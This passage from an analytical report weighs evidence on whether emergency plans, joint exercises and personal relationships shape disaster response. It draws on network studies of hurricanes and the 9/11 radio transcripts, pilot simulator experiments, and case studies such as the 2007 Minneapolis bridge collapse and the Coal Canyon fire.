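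In public health and medical services, one organization was the official lead, another was seen as the most influential, and a third was the most central in practice. In five of seven general functions, such as logistics and public information, participants also disagreed with the plan about who was most influential.

Three-quarters of respondents said they understood the plan only "a little", but this figure is approximate. Three-quarters of 26 is 19.5, so some of the 26 must have skipped the question. Directors may also know the plan less well than the emergency planners who work for them. The paper has some inconsistencies too, such as reporting the accuracy of participants' views of the public health network as zero in the text but 12 and 13 percent in the table.

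Choi acknowledged that the mismatch can have innocent reasons. The law may give decision-making power to an agency that is badly placed to pass on information, and that agency may work closely with another that is better placed. This is likely in Los Angeles, where the county, not the city, provides public health services. Other mismatches arise because organizations' roles have changed and nobody has updated the plan, or because a particularly able person has moved their agency to the centre. In that last case, the plan has missed the effect of an individual, which is close to what emergency managers mean when they praise relationships. But Choi numbered the agencies to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell which explanation fits.

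Choi argued that a network should work better when all three versions agree, because people then know where to get accurate information. The study did not measure how well anyone handled the outbreak. Even if the argument is right, officials could act on it by correcting the plan, without introducing people to each other.

### Plans compared with hurricane responses

Plans matched records of major hurricanes in the United States even less closely. Dinh, Yang and Diesner (2024), in *From plan to practice*, used software to extract networks from federal, state and local guidelines, and from 109 situation reports and 28,050 tweets. (Agencies issue situation reports every day or so during an emergency to summarize conditions and who is doing what.) On average, the planned and observed networks shared about 10 percent of their organizations and 4 percent of the links between them.

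Overlap can be calculated in several ways, and a common one divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one, so these percentages do not mean that only one in ten organizations in the plans responded. Suppose a county's plan names 12 organizations, and reports on a hurricane mention 32, including 4 from the plan. Together the lists contain 12 + 32 − 4 = 40 different organizations, so the overlap is 4/40, or 10 percent, even though a third of the organizations in the plan appeared in the reports. If all 12 had appeared among the 32, the overlap would still have been only 12/32, or 38 percent, because the reports named so many more organizations than the plan did.

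Links almost always overlap less than organizations, because a link can match only if both organizations it connects appear in the plan and in the reports. The 4 shared organizations in the example can have at most 6 links between them. If the plan has 16 links and the reports have 36, with 2 in common, the overlap is 2 of 50 distinct links, or 4 percent. A low figure for links partly results from the low figure for organizations, so counting it as separate evidence against the plan would be a mistake.

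Dinh and colleagues called an organization or link a false positive if it was active but not in the plan, and a false negative if it was in the plan but not active. The false positives included many charities, volunteer groups and other nongovernmental organizations. Planners could have listed some of these in advance, such as a food bank that helps after every storm, but not others, such as a group that neighbours formed the morning after.

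Some false negatives are harmless, because a plan for many kinds of emergency should include people who are not needed in most of them. The 2004 plan for Brazos County, Texas, one of the plans that Robinson and colleagues studied, listed a radiological officer, who would normally have nothing to do in a hurricane.

The observed networks were most like the federal plans. Dinh and colleagues took this to mean that responders prioritized federal guidelines, although federal agencies may also be easier to find in official reports. According to *Enhancing Hurricane Emergency Response*, the University of South Florida's summary of the study, the researchers want clearer and more consistent protocols, training at every level of government, and plans that recognize the role of nongovernmental organizations and volunteers.

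### What the records leave out

Situation reports, like the documents from the Boston Marathon bombings, seldom record the personal contacts that matter most to the argument about relationships. Planned contacts can also go unrecorded, especially if they are so routine that nobody thinks to report them.

Missing records can make the measured overlap much lower than the true overlap. Suppose that 4 more of the planned organizations in the invented county worked through the hurricane, but no report mentioned them. The true overlap would be 8/40, or 20 percent, twice the measured figure.

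Butts, Acton and Marcum collected about 4,500 documents from the websites of 63 organizations for *Interorganizational Collaboration in the Hurricane Katrina Response*. They drew their network from 187 of these, nearly all situation reports, covering the two weeks up to 5 September 2005. They found 1,577 organizations, while Nohrstedt and colleagues cited a count of 580 for hurricanes Katrina and Rita together. How closely a plan matched the response would therefore depend heavily on which list it was compared with.

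Only 180 of the 1,577 organizations appeared in the reports of more than one source. Each of the other 1,397 would be missing from the network if the one source that reported it had not put its reports online. Organizations whose reports the researchers used had an average of 7.8 partners, while the others had 1. Agencies that issue reports are usually larger and busier, but they also have more opportunity to record their own contacts. Some communities in Louisiana had no telephone service for weeks, and an office without telephones could hardly have maintained a website.

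News coverage has different gaps. Robinson and colleagues found no mention of the county and city emergency management offices in news reports on evacuations in Brazos County from 2000 to 2005. In the county's plan, the emergency management office was one of only two bodies with links to all the others, so its absence from the news is not good evidence that it did nothing during Katrina. Texas A&M University dominated the news coverage but appeared only in the plan's annexes, so a researcher who skipped the annexes would have classed the university's work as unplanned.

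The match also depends on which organizations researchers include. *Automated Generation of Interorganizational Disaster Response Networks through Information Extraction* (2021) covers only federal organizations during ten days of Hurricane Harvey. Such a network would match a county's plan poorly even if every local organization had followed the plan exactly.

The Katrina network contains one clear match between plan and practice. The National Response Plan then in force made the American Red Cross a bridge between voluntary organizations, federal agencies, suppliers of medical and other relief, and the public. Butts and colleagues measured bridging by how often an organization lay on the shortest path between two others. The Red Cross had by far the highest score, more than twice that of FEMA. The match can't show whether the plan put the Red Cross in that position or described one it had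 held for decades.

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact ranked second on that measure. It is an agreement under which American states lend each other staff and equipment. A team that arrives from a distant state through the compact won't be in a county's plan, so it would count as a departure from the plan. But the states agreed on the compact in advance so that counties could get help from people they had never heard of.

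### Who coordinated by radio on 11 September

Recordings avoid some of these problems because they capture contact as it happens. On the morning of 11 September 2001, staff of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran the World Trade Center, used radios at the site and at nearby airports, tunnels and railways. The Port Authority released transcripts after the *New York Times* sued for them. *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) represents the transcripts as 17 networks, one for each channel. Police and security staff used nine channels, and people with no emergency role, such as maintenance workers, used the other eight.

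The researchers classed people as coordinators if they were in roughly the top tenth of their network both for the number of people they communicated with and for how often they lay on the shortest path between others. They then checked whether each person had an official coordinating role by looking for words such as "dispatcher", "desk" or "command" in the transcripts. The table combines all 17 networks.

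| | Coordinated | Did not coordinate | Share who coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official coordinating role | 24 | 73 | 25% |
| No such role | 161 | 1,724 | 9% |

About 87 percent of the coordinators had no official coordinating role. People with such a role were almost three times as likely as anyone else to become coordinators, though three-quarters of them never did. They were a small share of the coordinators because they made up only about 5 percent of the people on the radio.

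The 87 percent figure also depends on how coordinators are defined. The method identified 185 coordinators, but only 97 people had official roles. Even if all 97 had been coordinators, the other 88, or 48 percent, would have come from outside the official roles. The 87 percent should therefore be compared with 48 percent rather than zero, which still leaves a large gap. About a quarter of the people with official roles became coordinators, both among police and security staff and on the other channels.

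In the transcripts, operations staff who had left the towers tried to gather on a street corner but had to move on. One of them, John, proposed a square on Broadway to his colleague Jerry, then radioed a third, Frank, to send him there. Relaying the new meeting point required a working radio and knowledge of where people were. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts suggest that responders may also have tended to call whoever they had just heard on the air, or left coordination to colleagues in safer places.

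The coordinators need not have been especially well known beforehand. The researchers had no data on who knew whom, so the coordinators without official roles could have been popular colleagues or people who happened to answer first. The networks were also within organizations, whereas joint exercises are supposed to build ties between organizations. The researchers left out messages to whole groups, such as "all units", because they had no lists of who was listening. Dispatchers probably send many such messages, so the count may understate how much they coordinated.

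The researchers had no recordings from an ordinary day for comparison, and could not measure whether coordination by people in official roles worked better. They advised agencies not to restrict radio use to people in designated roles, because nobody can reliably predict who will need it. A plan can follow that advice by keeping spare channels open. Researchers can also simulate the loss of key staff to see how much a network depends on them.

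### What a mismatch can show

Suppose a chemical plant catches fire, and the county's plan already settles who orders the evacuation, which radio channel everyone uses, where the buses gather and who pays for them. The incident commander spends ten minutes on these matters and the next five hours on a nursing home that nobody had thought of. She deals with its manager, an oxygen supplier and a church with a wheelchair lift, none of them in the plan. A network of her contacts would look almost entirely improvised, but she had time for the nursing home partly because the plan had already settled matters such as the buses.

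Fieldwork supports the view that responses combine planned and improvised work. For *Network Management in Emergency Response*, Brooks, Bodeau and Fedorowicz observed preparedness and response exercises to study state-level emergency managers, who work between federal and local agencies. They found that these managers put much of the response together "just-in-time", and considered planning for this inherently difficult because crises are unpredictable. But they describe the managers as piecing together the "nonroutine portions" of the response, so the routine portions must be handled in some other way, plausibly by following a plan.

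Following a plan doesn't prove that the plan helped, either. Responders followed a casualty plan after the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, but other parts of the response went badly. To find out whether plans help, researchers would need to compare the results of similar emergencies in places with better and worse plans. Neither the Los Angeles study nor the hurricane study included such results.

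A mismatch between the plan and the response also doesn't show what responders relied on instead. They may have turned to old acquaintances, but they may also have relied on standard roles, followed orders from whoever was in charge, or worked with strangers who offered help. Nearly half of the ties in use at the Västmanland fire were new. To separate these possibilities, a study would have to record both the plan and the pre-existing ties for the same pairs of organizations. The table illustrates possible results with invented figures for 1,000 pairs.

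| Pairs of organizations | Number | Worked together in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Linked in the plan and by a pre-existing tie | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Linked in the plan only | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Linked by a pre-existing tie only | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Linked by neither | 900 | 18 (2%) |

Of the 62 pairs of organizations that worked together, 38 were not linked in the plan, and responders used only 24 of the 60 planned links. By the method described above, the overlap is 24/98, or 24 percent. Even so, organizations with only a planned link were ten times as likely to work together as those with neither a planned link nor an earlier tie. Earlier ties also don't account for all the unplanned partnerships, since 18 of the 38 were between organizations with no earlier tie. In this example, both the plan and earlier ties predict who works together, but the ties predict it better, which could not have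 been found by comparing the plan with practice.

Even these figures would not prove that the plan caused anyone to cooperate, since planners link organizations that they expect to need each other.

The closest evidence from a real emergency comes from the Dallas and Fort Worth area, which took in people fleeing Hurricane Katrina. Robinson and two colleagues found in 2006 that earlier relationships predicted much of who took part, especially among the leaders. Some of those relationships had little to do with emergencies. Other organizations joined spontaneously, with no earlier place in any emergency network. These findings support the view that existing relationships make up for some of what plans leave out. They give less support to exercises, since an exercise for emergency agencies would not have created the relationships that came from other kinds of work.

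Researchers can also ask responders how they used the plan. Okhai (2023), in a dissertation on Hurricane Irma, surveyed Florida emergency managers about how much they relied on plans and policies to make decisions. Okhai also compared seven counties' plans with their reviews of the response, and held focus groups about why the actual response networks differed from the planned ones. Asking managers directly can distinguish those who never opened the plan from those who used it for the first hour and then faced problems it didn't cover.

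## Experiments and simulations on familiarity in a crisis

Some of the best evidence on familiarity comes from pilots, because researchers can easily give friends and strangers the same problems in a flight simulator, which they can't do in a real wildfire. Aircraft crews also have standard roles and written procedures whether or not they have met before.

### Airline crews in a simulator

The best-known result came from research on tiredness. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, a NASA study, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) had 20 volunteer airline crews fly the same simulated flight. Most of the flight was routine, but an unexpected mechanical fault gave the crews a lot of extra work. Half the crews flew it within two or three hours of finishing three days of short flights, and the other half flew it after at least three days off duty.

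The crews who came straight from work were more tired, but an expert observer generally rated them better on points that mattered for safety. They also talked to each other more.

Familiarity might explain this. The blog Isegoria quotes the NASA researchers as saying that most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while the rested pilots usually had not flown together recently. The blog also reports that the researchers then regrouped the crews by whether their members had recently flown together, and that this mattered far more than tiredness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, described the result similarly in a 1994 study, writing that familiar crews performed better and made fewer serious errors.

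All the crews faced the same emergency, unlike the responders in any wildfire study. But the researchers had set out to vary tiredness, and pilots who had just flown together for three days had also had three days of recent practice. Separating the effects of familiarity and practice would require crews whose members had all been flying, but with other partners. If most of the ten tired crews had worked together, at most four could have been of this kind, which is too few to separate the effects.

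The NTSB looked for the same pattern in 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had found the crew's actions partly to blame. The captain and first officer were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents with relevant records (73 percent). They were on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 with records on that question (44 percent).

For comparison, the NTSB asked four airlines how long their pilots stayed paired during one month of 1993. Only two could supply figures in days. If a pair stays together for *n* days on average, about 1/*n* of all crew days are a pair's first day together, which gives estimates of 7 percent for one airline and 30 percent for the other. Even at 30 percent, the chance that 11 or more of 15 randomly chosen ordinary flights would fall on a first day is less than one in a thousand.

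So chance is a poor explanation, but there are others. The airlines' figures date from after the accidents, and the NTSB had records for fewer than half of the 37 cases. It cautioned in its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) that these cases were not necessarily representative. It also reported that 53 percent of the first officers whose experience was known were in their first year in the position. New first officers probably make more mistakes with any captain, and if airlines also move them between captains more often, the effect of their inexperience would look like an effect of unfamiliarity.

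### Crews that stay together

Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, tested whether spending much longer than three days together helps crews more. They studied 17 US Air Force tanker crews. Nine were fixed crews, whose members fly together indefinitely, and eight were formed crews, whose members fly together for a short time before moving on to other crews. All 17 flew the same simulated mission, which included an in-flight emergency, while trained observers recorded their errors and teamwork.

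The fixed crews made an average of 4.4 minor errors per mission, compared with 2.6 for the formed crews. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in teamwork. Barker and colleagues suggested that performance may decline when crew members know each other too well. This is plausible, since a pilot who has heard the same colleague read the same checklist many times may stop listening.

The evidence for a decline is weak. The observers compared the crews on at least three measures, and only one showed a difference. With three independent measures and the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one will show a difference when none exists.

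The finding of no difference in major errors is no more reliable. With 17 crews, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the average crew in the better group outperformed more than nine in ten crews in the other group. The researchers would have needed about 64 crews of each kind to have the same chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, which would still be well worth having.

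The two simulator studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. NASA compared pilots who had recently flown together with pilots who mostly had not, while the Air Force compared long partnerships with short ones. Perhaps most of the benefit of working together comes in the first few days, in which case emergency managers would not need to train with the same partners for years. But the studies used different aircraft, tasks and ratings, so this is only a guess. The formed crews' results also match what theories of swift trust and coordination by role would predict for people with the same training.

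### Sharing what only one person knows

In a flood, the water engineer, the ambulance dispatcher and the school superintendent each know things that the other two don't, whereas pilots in one cockpit can see most of the same instruments. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, studied how familiarity affects groups whose members have different information.

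In one experiment, groups of three people tried to solve a murder mystery. Some groups had three people who knew each other, some had three strangers, and some had two acquaintances and a stranger. In some groups, every member received all the evidence before the discussion. In the others, members had some evidence in common, but each also had several clues that nobody else in the group had seen.

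Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included acquaintances did best when the critical clues were divided among members. Strangers tended to combine their individual judgments, while acquaintances pooled their information.

Sharing information can change a group's decision, as an invented example shows. Three officials have to choose between a school and a sports centre as a shelter. All three know that the school has two advantages, a kitchen and a car park. The sports centre has a generator, a ramp and higher ground, but each official knows about only one of these, and each knows a different one. If they vote without discussion, each counts two advantages for the school and one for the sports centre, and the school wins by three votes to none. If they first tell each other what they know, the sports centre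 wins by three advantages to two. If all three had known everything at the start, a quick vote would have given the right answer, and a long discussion could have confused them but not improved the result.

Real emergencies usually resemble the divided version, so this result suggests that familiarity would help in them. It may also explain why some exercises do not show the benefit. When the facilitator of a tabletop exercise reads the same description to the whole room, participants have less need to find out what their neighbours know. Organizers could instead give each agency a few facts that the others do not have.

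Groups of two acquaintances and a stranger also did well when the clues were divided among them. If that holds more widely, not everyone on a team needs to have met before, which would help a county that can't introduce everyone. But these groups had only one stranger each, and a real operations centre may have dozens.

A murder mystery has one right answer and its players lose nothing by revealing a clue, whereas staff at an electricity company may be reluctant to admit that it has neglected a substation, even to people they know. The experiment also doesn't show whether acquaintances shared more because they trusted each other or because they had a better idea of whom to ask. An experiment by Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) supports the second explanation. They compared groups whose members trained together with groups whose members trained individually, and traced the effect on performance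 to transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what.

### Friendships within and across units

In larger organizations, the location of relationships may matter more than their number. Krackhardt and Stern (1988), in *Informal Networks and Organizational Crises*, studied this in simulated organizations, placing friendships either within units or across them.

Suppose an organization has 20 people in four units of five, with 30 friendships among them. If all 30 are within units, a warning from one unit to another has to go through official channels. If they are all between units instead, each of the six pairs of units could have five. Everyone would have the same manual, the same jobs and the same average number of friends in both cases, so comparing them can isolate the effect of where the friendships are. Because the experimenter decides this, the people with friends in other units need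 not be the most capable or sociable, as they may be at a real fire.

Krackhardt later co-wrote a book on networks in organizations. Its chapter *Organizational Crises* (2008) discusses how links between units help in a crisis. Many of these links arise by accident, when somebody changes departments and keeps in touch with old colleagues. The chapter compares these naturally formed networks with one designed from theory, and argues that natural ones tend to be "suboptimal, even dysfunctional" for the organization.

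If this is right, a joint exercise has an advantage over ordinary socializing because organizers can choose who meets. Firefighters left to themselves will probably have lunch with other firefighters. A unit whose members have all their friends elsewhere might do its own work less well, but an exercise can avoid that risk by adding contacts outside the unit without removing those within it.

Li et al. (2024), in *Leadership in a Crisis*, surveyed communication networks at 111 chain restaurants, with more than 3,000 employees in total, several times early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some managers connected employees who had not been in contact, while others created gaps that left people dependent on a go-between. Restaurants whose managers connected employees had closer-knit and more efficient networks, which were associated with faster growth in customer numbers and falling staff costs.

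Customers and wages are better measures of success than the self-ratings in most of the wildfire research. But this was a field study, and good managers may both introduce their staff to each other and run better restaurants. Staff also have time to build relationships while a restaurant recovers over several months, which responders don't have during a fire.

### Losing the people everyone calls

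Relationships can also make a group dependent on a few people. Fitzhugh and Butts (2021) studied 17 radio networks at the Port Authority on 11 September 2001 by removing people from the recorded calls without letting the others adapt. The networks held up well against random losses but were badly damaged by the loss of the best-connected people. *Calling The Dead* (Livas, Renshaw and Butts, 2023) simulated what would have happened to the same networks if some of the people on the air had suddenly stopped answering.

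To let the survivors adapt, Livas and colleagues used statistical models fitted to the real calls. The models score each possible next call with the same kind of exponential formula as the wildfire models. Each *s* now describes something about the situation so far, such as whether the caller has called that person before, how busy that person has been on the radio, or whether they have an official coordinating role. The probability that a call comes next is its score divided by the total for all possible calls.

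The researchers kept the first half of the real calls in each network, removed between 5 and 50 percent of the people, and simulated the next 600 calls. A removed person could no longer call anyone, but colleagues did not know this and could keep trying to call them. Depending on the version, the researchers removed the busiest people, those with official coordinating roles, or people chosen at random. They ran 35,700 simulations, including 1,700 in which nobody was removed.

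The table shows the average share of calls that went to people who could not answer. The specialist networks were those of staff trained for emergencies.

| Who was removed | Specialist networks | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| The busiest people | 31% | 27% |
| Official coordinators first, then others at random | 23% | 14% |
| People chosen at random | 12% | 10% |

The more a group had relied on someone, the more calls it wasted on that person once they were unavailable. Trained responders took longer to stop calling than maintenance workers and other staff, and the difference was largest when a group lost its official coordinators. A role can therefore create the same dependence as a personal relationship if nobody knows who takes over.

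The networks still functioned, however. Of the people who had been silent, 80 percent made a call during the simulation, compared with 41 percent when nobody was lost. On average, a message from one person could reach 22 percent of the remaining people through successive calls, up from 11 percent.

The method partly accounts for these improvements, because every simulation ran for 600 calls regardless of who was left. If a coordinator would have made 200 of those calls, her colleagues make 400 with her there and 600 without her, so more of them will probably make calls and form connections. In a burning building, they might have fallen silent. Livas and colleagues acknowledge that real losses could change how people behave, and that they could not measure how effective the reorganized networks would be.

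The simulation doesn't include data on who knew whom before that morning, so it can't show whether old friends adapt better than strangers. But Livas and colleagues do recommend training people to switch to another available colleague when someone goes silent. An exercise could practise this by sending the best-known coordinator home at lunchtime, which would also push participants to get to know the deputy.

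### From a cockpit to a county

Two airline pilots have the same employer, similar qualifications and the shared task of saving their aircraft. The NASA result therefore suggests that familiarity can help even when roles are clear, much as Nowell and Steelman found among wildfire responders. It provides little evidence about a fire captain and a bus manager, who have less in common and seldom work so closely.

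The ties in these experiments were also stronger than most exercises can produce. Over three days of short flights, two pilots take off and land together many times with real passengers aboard, whereas a participant in a tabletop exercise may speak for only a few minutes. Pilots also see each other make and correct mistakes, while officials in a tabletop exercise mostly hear what their colleagues intend to do.

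Timing may be an even greater difference. The tired NASA crews entered the simulator within hours of their last flight, when what they had learned about each other was still fresh. People who meet at an exercise may not face an emergency together until years later. The experiment can't show how much of any benefit from the pilots' three days together would have remained after six months.

Airlines could test fairly cheaply whether familiarity helps pilots in an emergency. Many already put pilots through simulated emergencies every year, and their schedules record who has flown with whom. They could randomly pair some pilots with someone they had flown with six months earlier and others with someone they had never flown with, making sure that both groups had flown equally often in the past week. This would separate the effect of familiarity from that of recent practice, and would test relationships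 about as old as those that emergency managers have to rely on.

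## Emergencies in which responders credited relationships

After several well-known emergencies, responders told investigators that already knowing one another had helped. The fullest account comes from Minneapolis, where a motorway bridge fell into the Mississippi River during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007.

### The Minneapolis bridge collapse

About 120 vehicles carrying 160 people were on the bridge when it fell. Thirteen people died and more than 100 were injured. Survivors were in the water, on both banks and on broken slabs of roadway, where several vehicles were burning. The state operated the bridge, the county sheriff had authority over the river and the city over its banks, so no single agency could run the whole rescue. The police also had to consider whether terrorists had destroyed the bridge.

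The last living victim was on the way to hospital by 7:55 p.m., less than two hours after the I-35W bridge collapsed. Emergency medical crews took 50 patients to hospital that evening, and all but one survived. Two investigators asked key staff of the main response agencies why the response had gone so well. The U.S. Fire Administration's *I-35W Bridge Collapse and Response* (2007) reports that the answer was "relationships", "without exception".

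The investigators traced these relationships to years of shared planning, training and exercises. In March 2002, 80 senior officials from the city, the county and the state attended a four-day FEMA course in Virginia. They tested the city's emergency plan against several invented disasters, then set up teams back home to fix its weaknesses. The agencies kept training together, and more than half of the city's 4,000 employees received some training in the national system for managing emergencies. By 2007, according to the investigators, responders knew each other's names and faces and knew whom to call for what.

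In one case, officials worried that the governor and the mayor would give the public different information. State emergency managers knew their counterparts in the city's office, so they called and arranged a joint release.

It is harder to say what would have happened if they had been strangers. The state had opened its own operations centre by 6:20 p.m., was in immediate contact with the city's centre and sent a liaison officer there, so an official who knew nobody could have made the same request through that officer, perhaps a few minutes later. But politicians' staff can be touchy about who speaks first, and a request from a stranger might have started an argument.

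Other useful relationships formed outside exercises. A police commander had learned what a long operation requires while leading officers sent to Hurricane Katrina, and had agreed with a local Target store on a list of supplies such as water, cots and generators. When he phoned the store, it sent a team to work out what the responders needed and delivered the first pallets 45 minutes later. Anyone with that list and the store's number could probably have made the call.

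The sheriff's office had responded to incidents on the county's lakes and rivers for decades, often with the Coast Guard, the Army Corps of Engineers and local fire departments. It also had a mutual aid agreement with the area's police forces dating from 1967, with a yearly refresher course. By the time of the emergency, joint training and ordinary work had been reinforcing each other for 40 years. Twelve agencies brought 28 boats within the first hour.

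The 2002 course probably could not have sustained the city's relationships on its own. If a fifth of its 80 participants had left their jobs each year, as in the earlier example of staff turnover, only about 26 would have remained after five years. Either Minneapolis retained unusually many of its leaders, or later exercises and daily work supplied many of the ties. The timing also helped. The investigators noted that, in many respects, the most seasoned commanders and department heads were available that night. The response to a collapse at three in the morning might have depended more on their deputies' relationships.

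### What Minneapolis bought

After the course, the city also set aside $20 million for new radios. It spent $5.2 million on a dispatch system that could map the location of emergency vehicles and $8 million on teams for hazardous materials, collapsed buildings and bombs. Doyle (2009), in *A Model for Emergency Preparedness and Response in the 21st Century*, a student paper on the response, puts the whole programme at $60 million over five years.

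The effects of the exercises and the spending are hard to separate, because the city had concluded from the exercises that it needed the special teams. Responders also praised the radios about as warmly as they praised their colleagues. They told the investigators that the new system "saved our lives". Callers found it too busy only once, for 12 seconds.

The public works department provides a rough comparison. Its staff had trained with the other agencies, and its leaders went straight to the city's operations centre. But the department was not on the shared radio system, and most of its people worked from a conference room elsewhere because the centre was too small. They anticipated many of the responders' needs, such as fuel, lights and barricades, but at times did not know what was happening in the wider response. Knowing the police and fire commanders evidently did not make up for lacking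 the shared radio and working outside the centre.

### What went wrong in Minneapolis

The police and fire commanders had a good relationship but set up separate command posts. The fire department's was on a neighbouring bridge, where the commander could see the whole collapse, and the police department's was outside the Red Cross building. Both departments had trained in unified command, and the two commanders kept in close touch by radio, but they did not form a unified command until the rescues were over. As a result, the director of the ambulance operation had no single point of contact. This suggests that joint training and mutual trust are not enough to ensure a unified command, though the investigators did not link any death to the separation.

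Around 7 p.m. an engineer doubted that the wreckage was stable, and the fire commander ordered everyone off it. Firefighters left immediately, but many police officers and ambulance crews stayed, and the wreckage did not collapse. Some of those who stayed may not have heard the order or known what the horns meant, and others may have refused to abandon trapped patients.

Direct calls between people used to dealing with one another caused a different problem. Under the regional plan, ambulance crews should have reported to a control centre, which would spread patients among hospitals and keep track of them. But on ordinary days, crews phoned emergency departments directly because the doctors there preferred it, and they did the same on the night of the collapse, despite repeated instructions from dispatchers. As a result, the centre tracked only 20 percent of the patients, hospitals were confused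 about how many more to expect, and it took longer to find out where everyone had gone.

Relationships also failed to make up for a gap in the city's plan, which did not mention a centre for victims' families. The police, the Red Cross and the city's health department opened one within two hours, but for the first several hours nobody was sure who was in charge. Staff recorded details about missing people poorly, which made it harder to identify the dead. According to the investigators, the families still received good care.

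Navy divers did some of the most difficult work, although nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they had met the local teams before. Local officials requested them when President Bush visited on 4 August and asked what the city needed. A Navy commander arrived within 12 hours, and the divers soon began working within the county sheriff's command structure. They searched for bodies in fast, dirty water full of sharp steel. By the time they started, the emergency was five days old and responders had time for briefings, which they had not had on the first evening.

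### The Pentagon and New York in 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon in Arlington County, Virginia, killing 125 people in the building and everyone on the plane. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission called the emergency response mainly a success. It credited the professional relationships and trust among responders, the Incident Command System, and the region's practice of responding jointly. Many of the fire and police agencies had worked together at regional events and in exercises, and many were preparing for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, due in Washington later that month.

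These advantages were all present at once, and the Commission did not try to estimate how much each contributed. One of the most important decisions that morning may have depended little on relationships. At 9:55 the incident commander ordered everyone out of the damaged part of the building, and it partly collapsed two minutes later without injuring any responders. The commander could clearly see the crash site and had undisputed authority to give the order. Trust may have made people obey faster, but the Commission presented no evidence about that.

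The 9/11 Commission warned that the Pentagon and the World Trade Center were "not comparable". In New York, police and firefighters had separate command posts and did not coordinate their searches of the towers, but the fires were also about 1,000 feet up and tens of thousands of people were in danger. The Pentagon site was at ground level, stood apart from other buildings and was relatively easy to secure. Even at the Pentagon, people turned up without being asked, radio channels were overloaded and mobile phones were of little use.

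The Commission was more cautious about New York's failures than about Arlington's successes. It said that too many variables were involved to quantify the harm caused by the lack of coordination between the city's police and firefighters. For the same reason, it is hard to measure what good relationships achieved at the Pentagon.

Arlington County hired a contractor for its own review, and the contractor held 92 debriefing sessions and interviewed about 475 participants. The review's introduction attributes the fire department's success to hard work, sound organization, extensive training and outstanding leadership. The list does not include relationships, although "training" may cover them.

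The review's introduction also describes an earlier collaboration. After the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, Arlington's fire chief, Edward Plaugher, worried that American responders could not handle such an attack. He chaired a committee of the region's fire chiefs and asked its parent council to write to the president for help, which led to a federal project to build the country's first local team for chemical and biological attacks. The team's successor helped at the Pentagon. Relationships among the chiefs had produced a trained and equipped team years before the emergency, and its usefulness did not depend on the same chiefs still being in their jobs.

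New York City's emergency management office was based in the World Trade Center complex. The Commission found that the office's headquarters did not bring the agencies' information together, even before its staff had to leave. The building collapsed that afternoon, and the city had to set up a new operations centre elsewhere. In their study of how it did so, *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003) concluded that the organization survived the loss of its building and that existing relationships eased communication. They also credited the ample supply of people, equipment and space, and the fact that responders kept their established roles.

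This case is in some ways a better test than Minneapolis, because the city lost its equipment but kept its staff. If the centre had depended mainly on its maps, screens and telephones, it should have struggled more. But the staff who knew one another also knew their jobs, and replacement equipment arrived quickly, so strangers with the same roles and supplies might also have managed, though probably more slowly.

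### A voice on the radio at Coal Canyon

A striking example of trust comes from a much smaller emergency, a wildfire that trapped two firefighters in their engine at Coal Canyon, South Dakota, on 11 August 2011. They tried to drive out, met a wall of flame and reversed into a bank, where the engine stalled. Wildfire Today's *Report released for the fatal Coal Canyon Fire* describes how the engine caught fire around them and how a helicopter pilot who tried to drop water on it could not at first see it through the smoke. Other firefighters tried to reach the two men, but the heat drove them back.

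Reese, a firefighter on the road, then saw the flames drop slightly. He radioed that now was the time to get out if they could, and that they had only 50 feet to go. The driver got out and survived. The crew lead, Trampus Haskvitz, died.

When investigators asked the driver why he had left his fire shelter and run, he said he had a close relationship with Reese and had gone "because of who he is and because it came from him" (Mayhew and Summers, 2015, *Wildland Case Studies Show Why Trust Matters*).

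Granovetter's theory predicts that personal history should matter most for requests like this one. The driver could see only smoke and flame, had no time to check the advice, and might have died following it. He could have learned little about the quality of Reese's judgement from a job title. The interview also identifies the relationship, the message and the action that followed, which makes it far more specific than a general remark about teamwork.

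It is unclear what the driver would have done if he had not known Reese. The cab was burning and growing harder to breathe in, so he might have run if a stranger had suggested it, or on his own. He might also have run a minute later and died. Reese's position on the road mattered too, because he could see a gap in the flames that the trapped men could not. If Reese had misjudged the gap, the driver would have trusted him and run into the fire.

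Mayhew and Summers believe that both men trusted Reese and decided to run, but that Haskvitz could not get away in time. Investigators could ask only the driver about this. If Mayhew and Summers are right, trust gave both men a chance to escape, but other factors determined who survived.

The case is better evidence about trust than about exercises. Mayhew and Summers credit the relationship to joint training, which in that area included large simulated incidents, live-fire exercises and classes. But the driver, as they quote him, does not explain how he and Reese had become close. Relations between the local agencies had once been "very contentious", and repairing them had taken ten years of deliberate effort. It is not clear that one tabletop exercise a year would have had the same effect.

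The article also describes a case in which a single meeting may have helped. In May 2008, several agencies fighting a fire in Southern California could not reach one another by radio. In October they met to discuss the problem and work through an imaginary fire on a sand table, a model of the terrain. The following month, a much more serious fire broke out in the same area, and six incident commanders had to share command. Arnie White, a retired state fire official, said that the October meeting had made this easier because people recognized one another and had already spoken.

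During that same November fire, however, flames trapped an engine, and its crew shouted for help over the radio. Crews from a neighbouring agency were close by but heard nothing because they were on a different channel. The six commanders knew one another, but that could not put these crews in contact. The next spring, the agencies adopted a common communications plan, along with joint training and informal lunches. When the response to a small grass fire went smoothly in 2012, a new battalion chief credited the relationships, but by then the agencies had also changed their radio arrangements.

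### Credit Suisse in 2023

The rescue of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse makes it a little easier to distinguish the effect of relationships from the effect of plans, because the authorities prepared a plan together and then did something else.

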